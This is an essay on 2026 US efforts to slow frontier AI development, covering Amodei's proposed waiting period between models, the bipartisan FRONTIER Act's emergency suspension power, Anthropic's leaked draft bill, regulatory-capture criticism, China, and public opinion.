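In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. OpenAI later opposed California's SB 1047, and by 2025 it had dropped its call for licensing. That year Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 changed OpenAI's tone again. It forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,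 OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and numbered 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

The employees were asking for the ability to slow down, which is much easier to sign than a call for an actual slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in the same spirit, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz reproduces the company's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

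Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down now because capabilities had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. It also rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

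The speed limit, the newest part, would make a developer that finishes a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei hopes this would stop a loop in which each model quickly produces a better one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and it has delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors.

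Waiting periods of 14 to 90 days would not delay advanced AI by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay to training would postpone it by only two or three days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. A regulator would have to make the wait considerably longer to gain the "extra year or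 two" that Amodei had hoped for.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill sorts developers above $10^{26}$ operations by size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also let a federally licensed evaluator assess it every six months, as PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* explains.

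The emergency power applies to all of them, including a start-up with no sales. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. Executives who wilfully disobeyed would also risk ten years in prison, which might deter a company rich enough to consider paying the penalty to stay ahead.

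Two provisions help developers. The first would prevent any official, including the president, from stopping a model on these grounds in any other way. Some executives would welcome that because they thought the Trump administration's improvised interventions earlier in the year were worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). The second would let the Commerce Department raise the $10^{26}$ threshold but not lower it, so if better methods made smaller models dangerous, the department would need Congress to lower the threshold.

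King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to evaluators who can update them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had said much the same of the broader draft the bill came from, but thought that draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws. The bill still overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. It has not left the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

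### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed independent tests for models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and a government power to block dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. Politico published a draft bill in October that the company had been circulating in Congress, and it was milder than the FRONTIER Act on the points that matter most. Amodei's November essay then moved closer to the stricter bill:

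| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops a model | Commerce secretary | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Government, through a defined administrative process |
| What they can stop | Development, release, internal use | Release or use | Training, release, internal use |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register, with no set standards | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
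| State frontier laws | Partly overridden | Partly overridden | States may go further in most areas |

Under the draft, the court would not have had to defer to Commerce. It would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, relays the objection that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could also have competed to offer the easiest audit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode who was "viscerally angry" about it.

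Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals as legislative text, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, because a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would settle for. Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Hashim credits the draft with better security rules than the FRONTIER Act, but the rest of it would surprise a reader who knew only Amodei's essays.

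### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant the kind of self-serving regulation that Stigler described. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies want to block new competitors. The worry extends beyond the right. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

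The charge fits a licence best, since newcomers may not get one. It fits the waiting period badly because that rule most burdens whoever has the strongest model, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with federal rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company looking for shelter would normally ask for immunity from lawsuits in exchange for compliance.

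The October draft is better evidence for Sacks, because it would have protected developers from state rules and slowed federal intervention. But by that reasoning he should prefer the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress wrote and which Anthropic evidently found too strict. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on bad faith. Even a sincere company has a conflict of interest when it chooses how fast its own industry should go, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November.

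### The case that strict limits are infeasible

Sceptics usually argue first that if American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the United States will lose its lead and the world will get the dangerous models anyway. This argument is strong against a long American pause but weak against a 90-day wait or an occasional emergency order, unless the lead is only a few months. Amodei would protect the lead with the three chip bills in the defence package. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so wants the United States to pause and then negotiate with China.

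China is less hostile to regulation than the argument implies. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public. This is a kind of release licence, though officials use it largely to control content. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of this is an offer to limit training, and China's global action plan of July 2025 called for cooperation on safety but contained no compute limit.

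A shared cap might even appeal to Beijing, because it would restrict the country with more chips more heavily. Inspections are a bigger obstacle than the cap itself. Beijing objected to the mere possibility that Nvidia's chips had tracking features, and MIRI's treaty would put foreign monitors in charge of every large cluster in China. American companies would dislike foreign monitors nearly as much.

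The second premise, that a few rich companies will always defeat rules that impose large costs on them, described 2024 well. In 2026, however, the frontier developers are divided, and some of them are asking for rules. They are also in what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, because each would accept a slower pace if the others did, but none wants to slow down alone. A law that applied to all of them would solve that problem, which is a respectable reason for a company to want one. Chipmakers, utilities and construction unions have no such dilemma. They would fight a cap because it would threaten their largest orders, but a blocking power would barely affect them.

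Investors have put enormous sums into data centres, and sceptics expect them to resist anything that leaves chips idle. A cap on training would waste little of this investment, because most of the chips could run models for users instead. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. This suggests that the announcement did not alarm investors, although the promise was small and one morning's trading is weak evidence. A halt could alarm them more, because share prices reflect an expectation of much better models.

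### Do voters care enough?

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A Future of Life Institute survey found that 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its wording may be biased, but Gallup does not, and it found an even larger majority for a milder proposal.

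The main weakness of this support is that voters give the issue low priority. When Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned technology, so a senator could ignore the 80% at little political risk. The risk is greater after an autumn in which towns voted against data centres by wide margins, although those voters were mostly objecting to electricity bills and noise. Pollsters also usually haven't described the drawbacks of slowing down. "More slowly" sounds painless, and some of the 80% would change their minds if the question mentioned their retirement savings or a Chinese lead.

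Politicians in Washington have responded to the mood but have not yet passed a law. Democrats take over Congress in January, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that they were preparing a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to pursue a bill but to meet resistance from the White House. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, although his administration's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Even if he supported voluntary evaluators, he could still veto a bill that made them compulsory.

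The companies' support may not help much. Curi (2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*) found in October that lawmakers and White House officials now saw AI leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) wrote in the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Agreeing with a principle and accepting a bill

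Most support for slowing AI is for the general principle. The employees' letter did not commit anyone to a date or a number, and poll respondents do not have to choose between bills. The evidence from legislation is more mixed.

Massachusetts senators proposed that large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they want limits, but *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* (The Information) reported that the companies could not agree on this proposal. In Congress, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put that bill on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited by Newsquawk (2026). Anthropic, the most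 vocal company in calling for a federal law, may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

A company's position on the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is therefore more informative than its essays, because the power would let a politician stop the company's main product on a preliminary finding. Amodei accepts something similar in principle in his essay, but a public endorsement of that section of the Act, including the 45-day wait before court review, would be stronger evidence of support than another statement of principles.

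### Who is missing from each coalition

A blocking power needs the fewest new supporters. The bill to create it has sponsors in both parties, and developers can see a benefit in replacing improvised intervention with a fixed procedure. It still lacks the support of President Trump and of those who defend state laws, including many of the Democrats now taking over Congress. The sponsors could win over defenders of state laws by narrowing the bill's preemption of those laws, but that would make it much less attractive to companies other than Anthropic. Without Trump's signature, they would need two-thirds of both chambers. They will also have to reintroduce the bill in January.

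A licensing law would need support from populists like Hawley, Democrats like Blumenthal and at least some frontier developers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders now say that developers should prove their safeguards work before they build smarter systems. This would amount to a licence if a government office judged the proof, but OpenAI has not endorsed a bill that would set up such a system. Companies that give their models away would resist, as Meta did in California, and so would Republicans who share Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture. A serious accident might persuade some of these opponents, particularly if the model that caused it had passed its developer's own tests.

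Developers that are short of compute are the obvious corporate allies for a cap, since it would let them catch up, but no large one has backed the idea. National security hawks, whose votes have carried every successful chip bill in committee, have not backed it either. They would see a cap that applied only in the United States as giving away the advantage that export controls protect. Opponents of data centres could supply some popular support, but a limit on FLOP would not lower electricity bills.

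An international halt would require the US and Chinese governments to agree at the same time and trust each other enough to allow inspections. In the US, a treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt, has the support of some prominent researchers, and there is considerable public unease about AI. Bruce Yandle calls people who support regulation on moral grounds "Baptists" and those who profit from it "bootleggers". The support for a halt comes from Baptists, and no large American company would make money from one.
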